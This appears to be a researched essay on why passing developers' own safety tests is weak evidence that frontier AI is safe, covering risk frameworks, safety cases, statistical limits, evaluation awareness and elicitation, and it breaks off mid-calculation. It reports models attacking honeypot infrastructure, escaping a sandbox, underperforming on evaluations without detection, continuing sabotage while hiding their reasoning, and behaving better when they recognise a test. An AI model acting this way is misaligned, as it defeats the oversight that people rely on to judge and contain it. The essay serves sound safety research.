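# Why passing developers' own tests is weak evidence that frontier AI is safe, and what architectural and physical controls could add

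## What developers test and what they conclude from a pass

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A recent example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026. It writes software, browses the web and works through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Developers train a model on a huge amount of text and then on practice tasks, rather than programming each ability separately, and they find out what it can do mostly by trying it.

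Some of the abilities that models develop are dangerous, since a model that is good at repairing software is usually good at breaking into it too. So before a release, the developer tests the model for a short list of severe harms, compares the results with limits it set beforehand, and decides whether to release the model and with what safeguards. Laws and outside auditors now influence this process, but the developer still chooses most of the tests and makes the decision.

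Here, a "pass" is a result that favours release, meaning that the model tried a dangerous task and failed, or had a chance to misbehave and did not take it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) uses the word differently, and a model passes a test there when it succeeds at the dangerous task.

### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers try to bring out its full ability. Most of the work is elicitation, the developers' term for the prompting, tools and further training that bring out this ability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, run it at its highest settings, and give it the best available "scaffold", software that provides tools and lets the model work in steps.

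OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model has to turn a known security flaw into a working attack. Because a model may have read about known flaws in training, OpenAI also assembled a set of 20 serious flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, all disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

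A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. OpenAI built one after the Hugging Face incident in the summer of 2026, in which AI agents working through a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym broke into a third party's systems. It turned the hardest ExploitGym tasks, some of them impossible, into "honeypots" in which the model could either work on its task or attack the security infrastructure around it. With production safeguards off, Sol attacked the infrastructure in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

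In red-teaming, people or other models act as attackers and look for ways to make a system misbehave or to get around its safeguards. Much of Astra's red-teaming concerned jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Testers also replayed jailbreaks from earlier rounds and used automated attackers to look for new ones. Whether this kind of search finds a failure depends heavily on who is searching and for how long.

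Astra is much better than the other model at breaking into systems but, on this evidence, much less inclined to do it. Anyone who calls it safe can therefore no longer rely on a lack of skill, only on its inclinations and the safeguards around it.

### From a score to a decision

A test score means little until the developer has decided what it measures. OpenAI does this through its Preparedness Framework, which it still describes as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The framework starts with a threat model, a causal account of how a model's capability could lead to severe harm. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the biological threat model, a person with basic technical training gets enough help from a model to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI then sets a threshold, labeled High, which a model reaches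 if it gives such novices meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 gave them, enough to let them succeed.

No developer can test that directly, because it would mean watching novices build weapons, so OpenAI tests proxies. Its evaluations cover five stages, from the idea through acquisition to release, with questions on topics such as troubleshooting the laboratory work. They also check whether the model can use tools to order precursor materials online. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score at which the model may have the real capability. The results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group. If the scores stay below the thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. Otherwise, it can call for safeguards, or for slower and deeper work such as laboratory studies and expert red-teaming. The company's leadership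 makes the final decision.

A low score justifies "no further action" only if it shows that the model cannot do the proxy task, the proxy stands in for the real task, and the harm requires the real task. OpenAI openly treats one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, because prompting and scaffolding keep improving. Showing that the model cannot do a task requires an upper bound. OpenAI partly makes up the difference with safety margins, and says that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out.

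The same 2026 document sorts cyber, weapons and loss-of-control risks into three tiers each, and uses proxy tests to judge whether a model has reached a new tier. For harmful manipulation, such as covert influence on elections, OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it, which means some of the listed harms have no serious pre-release test.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1) is structured similarly. It defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and a newer, lower set of Tracked Capability Levels. Its "early warning evaluations" use thresholds meant to trigger an alert before a model reaches a critical level between full assessments. Google DeepMind also states the conclusion from a pass more bluntly than its competitors do. If a model reaches none of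 the levels, the company considers the risk acceptable for further development and deployment, because such a model "should not possess" the capabilities that the severe scenarios require. That conclusion depends almost entirely on whether the tests can support the inference that the model lacks those capabilities.

Anthropic has moved furthest from fixed tests. Its first policy, in 2023, tied capability levels to required safeguards, and the company committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, keeps capability thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned models (models with aims their developers did not intend) in positions of trust, and the automation of research. But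 Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in any detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It wants developers to make a strong argument for safety, and it publishes its own reasoning in Risk Reports every three to six months. Anthropic introduced this approach in a February 2026 rewrite of the policy. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had judged its model Claude Opus 4.6 to be below the threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that it found this harder and harder to rule out with confidence and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

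Under all three frameworks, a company whose model crosses a threshold looks for sufficient safeguards and can still release the model if it finds them. All three companies also allow for what competitors do, because one more release appears to add less risk if similar models are already available with weaker protection.

Astra went through the whole process in a little under four weeks. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, the one above High. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for such a model even during development. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how, that summer, the company paused part of its training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, cut riskier workloads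 off from the internet, and extended a monitoring system that uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the workloads it monitors. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that the safeguards were sufficient, and it released the model two days later.

### The safety case

Getting from test results to "safe enough" takes an argument, and other industries write that argument out. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, use the term "safety case" for a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Fields such as energy and transport developed the practice after accidents in the 1960s to 1980s weakened confidence that following design rules was enough. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. To do so, the developer has to show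 that it followed its own framework and explain why a model below the framework's thresholds is safe.

Buhl and colleagues sketch what a safety case for a current model might contain. The model must have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more. The evidence consists of capability evaluations, expert consultation, red-team reports and a forecast of how much better users will get at drawing out the model's abilities. They offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound. It is hard to see how evidence of this kind could support a number that small. Critics have long complained that safety cases in older industries create false assurance, and there is little empirical evidence either way. In a September 2026 post, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI called safety cases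 an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how difficult it will be to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power.

What sort of argument could go inside? Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish three that matter for present systems. An inability argument holds that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. A control argument holds that it could not do so given the measures around it. A trustworthiness argument grants that the model could and holds that it will not. (They add deference, in which credible AI advisers vouch for other systems, for a time when humans can no longer judge for themselves.)

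The inability argument is the one implicit in most of the frameworks above. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. A red team works out how users, or the model itself, could bring about the harm if nothing restricted the model.
2. The team designs proxy tasks, such that a model that cannot do them cannot carry out those strategies either.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks, even after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of how to do them.
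4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the relevant ability where a model has it.
5. The model will stay incapable for as long as the deployment lasts, whatever it learns and however people modify it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding harmful strategies, compared with the users and the model.

The third line is the failed test, and the failure is evidence only if the other premises hold. Clymer and colleagues single out the premise about the red team as hard to defend, because no team will think of every strategy or find the best scaffold for each. The premise about fine-tuning is also doubtful if a model can hold back on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected.

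Control arguments have much the same weakness. To show that the model cannot get past the safeguards, the developer has a red team try, so the evidence is again a failed attempt, although the team is now testing the safeguards as well as the model. Trustworthiness arguments rest on good behaviour across many tests. They fail if deployment differs from testing in some way that matters, if a rare input triggers behaviour that no test sampled, or if the model is behaving well only until it has a better opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to shift from inability arguments to control arguments and then to trustworthiness arguments as models improve. OpenAI has already had to make that shift for hacking with Astra.

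### Safety by construction

As developers mostly make them today, all of these arguments depend on the observed behaviour of a particular model. OpenAI would also accept a different kind of claim as part of a safety case for a misaligned model. Under the heading "System Architecture", it describes the claim that the model cannot do the harm because the design of the system and its permissions leave it no channel through which to act. The simplest example is an air gap, which means that the computer has no network connection to the outside. You can argue that a model on such a machine will not attack a power grid over the internet without knowing how good the model is at hacking.

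Safety by construction is assurance that rests on how engineers have built a system or its surroundings, rather than on how the system behaved in tests. A passed test shows that one model did not do the harmful thing on particular tasks under particular elicitation. The developer then has to argue that the result extends to other tasks and circumstances, and has to start again with the next model. A bound by construction, if it holds, covers every model at once, because no program running inside the enclosure can cause any of a specified list of outcomes. The questions are how far developers could rely on such bounds instead of tests, what trade-offs that would involve, and whether they could still rely on them as models become more capable. Developers already use constructions alongside tests, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, begins with containing models in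 sandboxes (sealed-off software environments) during research.

Every such bound rests on two assumptions. The first is that the enclosure is built as described. Whatever surrounded the agents in the Hugging Face incident did not confine them. In expert-led tests, OpenAI also saw Astra escape a browser's sandbox and run commands on the underlying machine. The bound therefore holds regardless of the model's ability only if the enclosure has no openings, and a very capable model is the kind most likely to find one. Engineers can look for openings by attacking the enclosure themselves. This still relies on testing, but they are testing something that people designed and can inspect.

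The other assumption is that the bound covers the harm. An air gap blocks attacks over a network, but it doesn't stop a member of staff from acting on the model's advice, or from copying out a program with a hidden flaw and running it elsewhere. Withholding the model's output from everyone would prevent this, but would leave no reason to run the model.

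## How much a passed test can prove

### What a clean run leaves open

A model that passes *n* trials without failing could still have a true failure rate above zero. If it fails each trial with probability *p*, independently of the other trials, it passes all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That probability is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this value of *p* the 95% upper bound, because at any higher failure rate the model would pass all *n* trials less than 5% of the time.

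After 1,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. Three million clean trials would lower the limit to one in a million. The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched, with its one in ten million chance of catastrophe per year, would need thirty million years of clean operation if testing were its only evidence.

Real test suites are much smaller. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tested four of Anthropic's models as simulated research assistants inside an AI company, with chances to sabotage safety research. In April 2026, UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reported no spontaneous sabotage from any of them in 297 scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, a model could still sabotage about 1% of such tasks. That bound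 may be too low, because the scenarios may not be independent. A thousand rewordings of one question provide far less evidence than a thousand separate questions. The bound also applies only to situations like the tested ones, and nobody has a record of the situations in which a future model might sabotage research, so testers have to guess which ones to include.

Aerospace engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. In 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how much testing it would take to show that a control system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails about once in ten billion hours. Testing a single copy would take 1.14 million years, on average, to produce one failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

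Extrapolating from past repairs does not shorten the wait by much. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as programmers removed the first six bugs. If the trend held, the program would meet the standard after 23 removals, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last of those bugs. Developers could also have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the output that most versions give. Two versions that each fail on one input in a million would both fail on one in a trillion, but only if they fail independently. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

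AI developers can shorten testing by running many copies of a model at once and faster than real time. Butler and Finelli grant that this can work for a system that acts rarely and runs quickly under test. In their example, a system that takes one input a month needs only 16 days of testing. But AI agents take many actions an hour, a long task can take hours to simulate, and someone then has to judge whether the model's actions were harmful. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concluded that the reliability that can be claimed for software on scientific grounds is "relatively modest". Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, writes that safety-critical systems need failure rates of around one in a hundred million per hour, and that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee them.

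### How often an unsafe system would pass

The 3/*n* bound treats every trial as an honest sample of the model's behaviour and ignores anything the developer believed beforehand. Bayes' rule brings in both the prior belief and the quality of the test:

P(unsafe | pass) = P(pass | unsafe) × P(unsafe) ÷ P(pass)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems are unsafe, and 99% of the safe ones pass a test, which is 891 systems. If 20% of the unsafe systems also pass, 20 of the 911 passing systems are unsafe, so a pass lowers the chance that a system is unsafe from 10% to about 2.2%. If 95% of the unsafe systems pass, 95 of the 986 passing systems are unsafe, so the chance falls only to about 9.6% and the developer learns almost nothing from the same result.

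Passing a test is evidence of safety only to the extent that unsafe systems would fail it, and for frontier models nobody knows how reliably they would. To measure this, testers would need a stock of models that they already knew to be unsafe. Some researchers build substitutes, called model organisms, by deliberately training a flaw into a model. Failures by real models also help. OpenAI's honeypots caught Sol, so they can expose at least one kind of unsafe model, and Astra's clean record on them is some evidence of safety. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company has retired two older tests of resistance to prompt injection (malicious instructions planted in material that a model reads) because recent models had "saturated" them, meaning that nearly all score close to the maximum. Passing those tests therefore no longer distinguishes one model from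 another.

Adding tests helps only if they miss different unsafe systems. Two tests that each let through 20% of unsafe systems would together bring the 10% down to about 0.45%, provided that an unsafe system that passes one is no more likely to pass the other. If both tests miss the same systems, the second adds nothing. Tests written by the same people, with the same software and in the same style, are likely to miss the same ones.

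A larger share of unsafe systems can pass when testers fail to bring out a model's full ability, when the model behaves differently under test, or when the developer has chosen or trained it to pass.

### Evaluation awareness

A model can behave better in tests than elsewhere only if it can tell the two apart, an ability called evaluation awareness. In 2025, Needham and colleagues found that frontier models could distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use at rates well above chance, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026).

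A model may recognise a test when asked but not mention it unprompted. When testers asked, every model in UK AISI's April study could reliably tell the sabotage scenarios from real use. How often models raise the possibility of a test unprompted varies a lot. They usually do so in their chain of thought, the text in which they work through a problem before answering or acting. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat older models with reasoning switched on, and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 36.3% of cases and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) notes that Anthropic reported a rate of roughly 9% of transcripts for Claude Opus 4.7 in one of its own alignment tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found a rate of 41.1% for Astra at high reasoning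 effort, according to the news site Forkast. The newsletter Transformer added that Astra mentioned the possibility much more often than Sol had.

These percentages come from different tests, so they can't be ranked against each other, and they depend heavily on what the model is doing. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reported that Neo Research, a lab in Singapore, had given the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for evaluation awareness. But *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), which studied how cues about preferences affect 15 models, found lower rates. Eleven of the models stayed below 5% under every condition, and Kimi K2.6 exceeded 5% only under some.

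A tester might set aside the samples that mention a test and score the rest, which would be 59% of Astra's samples. That works only if a model that doesn't mention a test hasn't noticed one, and there are reasons to doubt this. Opus 4.5 Preview mentioned testing about half as often as Sonnet 4.5 but was slightly better at recognising the sabotage scenarios when asked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In every model, a probe could separate test prompts from real conversations moderately well. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the probe's reading barely predicted which answers would contain one. The probes may have partly picked up the style of benchmark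 questions, so this is weaker evidence of awareness than it sounds.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* gives cleaner evidence. It describes a model trained to add type hints, a harmless kind of Python annotation, during evaluations but not in ordinary use. The model sometimes added them without mentioning testing in its reasoning. Among frontier models, *Where we are on evaluation awareness* cites Anthropic's Mythos as a case in which evaluation-aware behaviour appeared without any trace in the chain of thought. Counting how often models mention testing therefore gives only a minimum for how often they are aware of it. Even so, Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned testing so often.

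A model's awareness that it is being tested does not by itself harm the test. OpenAI distinguishes "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, from "oversight gaming", in which it acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result's intended meaning. The harm therefore depends on how often such reasoning changes the model's behaviour.

Models often behave differently when researchers directly change their awareness of being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that models took more covert harmful actions after researchers removed this awareness, and fewer after they added it. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values silently bias their answers. Opening every prompt with a note that it belonged to an evaluation sharply reduced the bias in almost all the models. *When Do Language Models Cross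 the Line?* (2026) reports that such a notice made models look safer on three kinds of misbehaviour: they distorted information less, took fewer risky paths to a goal, and selectively underperformed slightly more. The increase in underperformance is a problem for capability evaluations, where a model passes by performing poorly.

Other results are weaker or mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing statements of awareness had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. The earlier *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) found a significant effect on safety behaviour that differed between models. But Bharadwaj summarises work by the interpretability company Goodfire and UK AISI, which found that newer open-weight models state their awareness more often and that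 this inflates their measured safety.

The effect seems real but uneven, and it mostly makes models look safer. But even a small average effect would not be very reassuring. Under Bayes' rule, the strength of a pass as evidence depends on how often *unsafe* systems pass. A study of mostly well-behaved models reveals little about that, because a model with no unsafe behaviour to hide will act the same way whether or not it recognises the test.

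### Choosing and training until a version passes

Developers test versions of a model during development, fix what fails, and release a version that does well enough. The released version therefore passes partly because developers used test results to repair and select it.

Suppose a fault in training has made every version of a model unsafe, and the developer tests ten versions with the same test as before, which 20% of unsafe systems pass. If the results were independent, the probability that at least one version passes would be 89%. A pass would then lower the original 10% probability that the model is unsafe only to about 9%, not to 2.2%. Because versions of one model resemble each other, their results are not fully independent, and the right figure lies somewhere in between. An outsider who hears only that the released version passed cannot make this calculation, because they don't know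 how many versions were tested.

Training against a test, unlike selecting among existing models, changes the model. When a developer trains away the failures that a test has found, the underlying fault may be gone entirely or only in situations that resemble the test, and the model passes in either case. OpenAI trained Astra with GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and also used GPT-Red evaluations to measure its resistance to prompt injection. The rate of successful defence rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. This is an improvement against attacks of that kind, but how far it extends to other kinds depends on whether Astra learned to resist manipulation or learned what GPT-Red tends to do.

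Training can also increase evaluation awareness. *The Evaluation Differential* cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on training models not to scheme (pursue aims covertly). Covert behaviour fell, but the models also became more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from recognising the test. Models may also learn about evaluations from their training data. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a 2026 study by Deckenbach and colleagues suggesting that such knowledge can make models behave more safely even when they never mention a test.

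Testing many versions of a model can still strengthen the evidence, because a model that was hiding its aims would have had to hide them at every stage, including earlier ones when it was less capable and more likely to reveal them. A developer that reads the whole sequence of results, including failures, has better evidence than one that keeps only the last score.

### Systems that no finite test can tell apart

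Would more testing eventually settle the matter? Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, offers a theorem to the contrary. It treats a test as a finite set of possible interactions, and a system as a rule that gives the probability of each action. The rule can depend on the interaction so far and on any hint that a test is under way. The theorem makes three assumptions:

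1. Testers observe behaviour only on a finite set of interactions.
2. Systems can make their behaviour depend on hints of a test.
3. There are two systems that behave identically throughout the tested set and differently outside it.

This holds because the probability of any transcript is the product of the probabilities of the tester's moves and the system's moves. Inside the tested set, the two systems make the same moves with the same probabilities, so both produce any given transcript with the same probability. No rule for telling the systems apart by their transcripts can therefore do better than guessing.

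Santos-Grueiro illustrates the idea with an agent that has to cross a grid containing lava. The bridge has guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in later use. One agent avoids lava regardless. Another has learned to steer by the guardrails and fails when they are missing, while a third takes a risky shortcut wherever there are few guardrails. All three look the same in the test, although the second and third are unsafe. A model can therefore pass a test and still be unsafe without trying to deceive anyone. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small open-weight model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when it saw explicit signs of an evaluation and behave differently otherwise, which shows that such models can exist.

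The theorem proves less than it may seem to, because its conclusion follows almost entirely from its third assumption. If there are two systems that agree on everything the testers can see, the testers can't tell them apart, even if nothing hints to the systems that they are being tested. The same argument applies to a pocket calculator after any finite number of sums, and people have good reasons to trust calculators.

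The theorem shows that a bad twin exists among all possible systems, not that training is likely to produce one. In terms of Bayes' rule, it sets the chance that the twin passes at 100% but doesn't give the prior, the probability before testing that a system is such a twin. Santos-Grueiro calls the result conditional and notes that inductive biases, the tendencies of a learning process to favour some patterns over others, could determine behaviour outside the test. People trust calculators because they know how engineers designed them and why a circuit that adds correctly in one case will do so in another. Nobody has a comparable account of what training favours in frontier models. The theorem also covers only evidence from inputs and outputs, and it concerns what testers can infer about a system, not what they can prevent it from doing.

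The same paper gives a more practical bound. A model can behave differently in tests than in real use only if its observations help it tell the two apart. The probability of any behaviour can differ between the two settings by at most √(2*I*), where *I* is the information those observations carry about whether the model is in a test. For example, a cue that lets a model guess correctly 57% of the time, instead of the 50% expected by chance, carries about 0.01 nats (a unit of information), so the difference is at most 14 percentage points. This is a good theoretical argument for realistic tests, at least where the harm is common. To rule out a difference of one in a million with this bound, testers would have to keep *I* below about 5 × 10⁻¹³ nats, which is too small for anyone to measure.

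### Where tests are enough, and repairs for the rest

Testing is still useful for harms that are narrow, frequent and moderate. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer to one request in a hundred, 300 trials have a 95% chance of producing at least one. Butler and Finelli accept that experiments can measure low and moderate reliability, but object to claims of extreme reliability. Developers also know what situations involving common harms look like, because users produce them every day. OpenAI builds some of its tests from difficult conversations in real use, keeps monitoring the same categories after release, and adjusts the safeguards when needed.

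In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol did. A sample that large is a reasonable way to find out whether a fairly common fault is becoming rarer. But even a spotless record on 54,000 tasks would only put an upper bound of about 56 per million on the failure rate. That is too high where one failure could kill thousands of people and the developer cannot wait to count such failures after release before making changes.

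For rarer and more serious harms, testers have tried to make the tests more realistic. Souly and colleagues started with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model simulates the users and computer systems that the tested model deals with. Without enough guidance, the simulating model invents suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results. So the researchers studied how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, works with its tools and with Anthropic's servers, and built a close imitation. They gave models pairs of transcripts of ordinary programming work, one real and one simulated, and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, Opus 4.5 Preview, was right 62% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 judged the new set-up less test-like than the original Petri in 74% of cases.

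Models mentioned testing less often in the new set-up, but when asked, they could still tell the sabotage scenarios from real work. The task itself probably gave the scenarios away, because assistants are rarely asked to reduce the autonomy of the model that will replace them. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, which examined open-weight models in scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave, also found that awareness of being tested depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario was.

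Souly and colleagues have a partial answer. If the same odd task came up in real work, the model would presumably suspect a test there too and behave as it did in the test. That safety would depend on the model's mistake, and it would weaken as companies routinely gave models such work and the models learned that it was often real.

Making tests more realistic also brings back the selection problem. In Petri, the simulating model can rewind a conversation and try again if the tested model refuses or mentions a test. This yields transcripts with fewer mentions of testing. But Souly and colleagues warn that the simulating model may be selecting branches where it fails to detect the tested model's awareness of the test. They expect this effect to be small with current models.

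UK AISI has also tested whether models will continue sabotage that is already under way. The testers give a model a task history in which an earlier agent has begun to sabotage the research. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued, its outputs hid what its reasoning contained in 65% of cases, compared with 5 to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. All four models had the same clean result on the ordinary sabotage test, so this test showed differences that the other did not. It is less clear what these results predict, because models may rarely inherit a half-finished sabotage attempt in real work, and UK AISI does not know whether a model that continues one is more likely to start one.

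Held-out tests address the training problem. The developer keeps some tests or attackers out of training and uses them only to measure the result. In one set of jailbreak tests for Astra, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. In another, held-out attackers quite different from those used in training probed the model over several turns and adapted their tactics to its answers. Astra still did better against them than earlier models did. OpenAI calls this "promising evidence" that the robustness generalises, which seems fair, and it is much better evidence than a high score against familiar attackers.

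Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised the system card to explain which of its alignment tests it had built after training and how the honeypots related to training. The revision also added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A test's relation to training matters because the test is no longer held out once a developer uses its results to decide what to repair in the next version. The results have then shaped that version, so the developer needs a new test to evaluate it. Holding a test out also does not prevent evaluation awareness, since a model can recognise an unfamiliar test as a test.

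## Why tests written for one generation miss what the next can do

Suppose that a model cannot recognise a test, that nobody has trained it to pass, and that it does its honest best. Its failures would still show less than its successes. A model that breaks into a test network is able to break into that network. A model that doesn't break in may lack the skill, or its testers may have given it poor tools, poor instructions or too little time. From there, the argument about the next generation runs roughly as follows:

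1. When a model completes a dangerous task, it has the ability to do so.
2. When it fails, either it lacks the ability or the testers did not bring the ability out.
3. Testers look for the dangers they can imagine, with the elicitation methods they know.
4. A more capable successor may have abilities that nobody imagined, or that those methods do not bring out.
5. Clean results on the existing tests are therefore weaker evidence about the successor than about the models the testers had in mind.

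People disagree about how often a successor model has abilities that its tests miss, and whether testers could anticipate them. Few people would dispute that success at a task is stronger evidence that a model has an ability than failure is that it lacks one, or that testers work from what they know.

### Lower and upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a completed task gives a lower bound on a model's ability, because the model can do at least that much. A model that correctly answers 60% of a standard set of security questions will probably answer about 60% of other questions from the same set. But real attacks aren't limited to such questions, and a model may do much better where it has more freedom.

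Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on what a model can do, because testers have no principled way of knowing when they have brought out all of its abilities. More training, a better scaffold or a new way of interacting with the model could let it pass a test it had failed.

Barnett and Thiergart's main example comes from CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows in the tests, which are flaws that let a program write more data into a stretch of memory than fits there. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold. By their account, it then exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. The 5% score had badly understated what an existing model could do.

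Most cases of under-elicitation are less dramatic. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, used a benchmark of software engineering tasks to compare models in a basic scaffold with the best agents built by outside developers. In late 2024, the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, a new model in a basic scaffold had not matched the best agent built on the previous generation, so a tester with basic tools could underrate a model by about a generation. The difference has since shrunk, but AISI is unsure whether that is a real trend or the benchmark has just become too easy. It acknowledges that it may generally underestimate the most that models can do.

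A model can also pick up a missing skill while it works, from examples or documents in its prompt, which makes partial failure hard to interpret. AISI found, for instance, that models could retrieve the DNA sequences for a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that genetic engineers use) but struggled to design one from start to finish, partly because they joined sequences in the wrong order. A tester could record that as a failure, but the score wouldn't show whether the model would still fail if a user supplied a good worked example.

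How much elicitation is enough depends on whom the developer is worried about. For misuse, testers need only elicit more from the model than attackers can. They have some advantages, since they can use versions of the model that don't refuse and can fine-tune it. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work in principle, although testers might not match a well-funded state, and would lose their advantage if someone stole or published the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model).

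A model pursuing aims of its own may be better at using its abilities than testers are at eliciting them. Testers can elicit an ability by fine-tuning the model on worked examples, such as exploits of known kinds of flaws. But they have no examples of a kind of attack that no human has discovered, so they cannot elicit it this way.

"Cannot establish an upper bound" still seems too strong as a general claim. Nobody seriously worries that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, could take over a company network, partly because people have had years to try to get more out of it. These informal upper bounds get firmer as failed attempts accumulate. But a frontier model is new by definition, so developers have to make decisions about it when hardly anyone has tried to push it further.

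### Warning signs

Developers prepare for future models by looking for warning signs. In the procedure that *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes, testers work out how a future system could cause harm, decide which lesser abilities it would need first, and design tasks to test for those "precursor" abilities. If a model shows one, the developer stops until it has adequate precautions. AISI's tests of self-replication work this way, since a model that escaped human control might need to copy itself to other computers. Models' success rate on these tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

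Barnett and Thiergart describe three scenarios. In the intended one, the warning sign appears well before the danger, a scheduled test catches it, and the developer builds safeguards in time. In another, the gap between warning sign and danger is smaller than expected, and models cross it between scheduled tests. In the worst, there is no warning period because the dangerous ability arrives without the expected warning sign. The sign and the ability might also arrive together if they have a common cause, such as a better scaffold.

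The intended scenario works only if the precursor is necessary for the dangerous ability, testers can elicit the precursor, and the gap between the two is wide enough. Testers also need to track everything that makes models more capable, including better algorithms and data as well as more computing power. Barnett and Thiergart think some such orderings are plausible. For example, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated software with a hidden back door. But nobody has a method for predicting how large the gap will be, or whether there will be one, and there may not be many generations of models in which to build a track record before the danger arrives.

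A rough calculation shows how sensitive the warning period is. Suppose that testers measure tasks by how long they take a human expert, and that the length a model can manage doubles every *D* months. If a dangerous task is *g* times as long as the warning task, the warning lasts

*D* × log₂(*g*) months.

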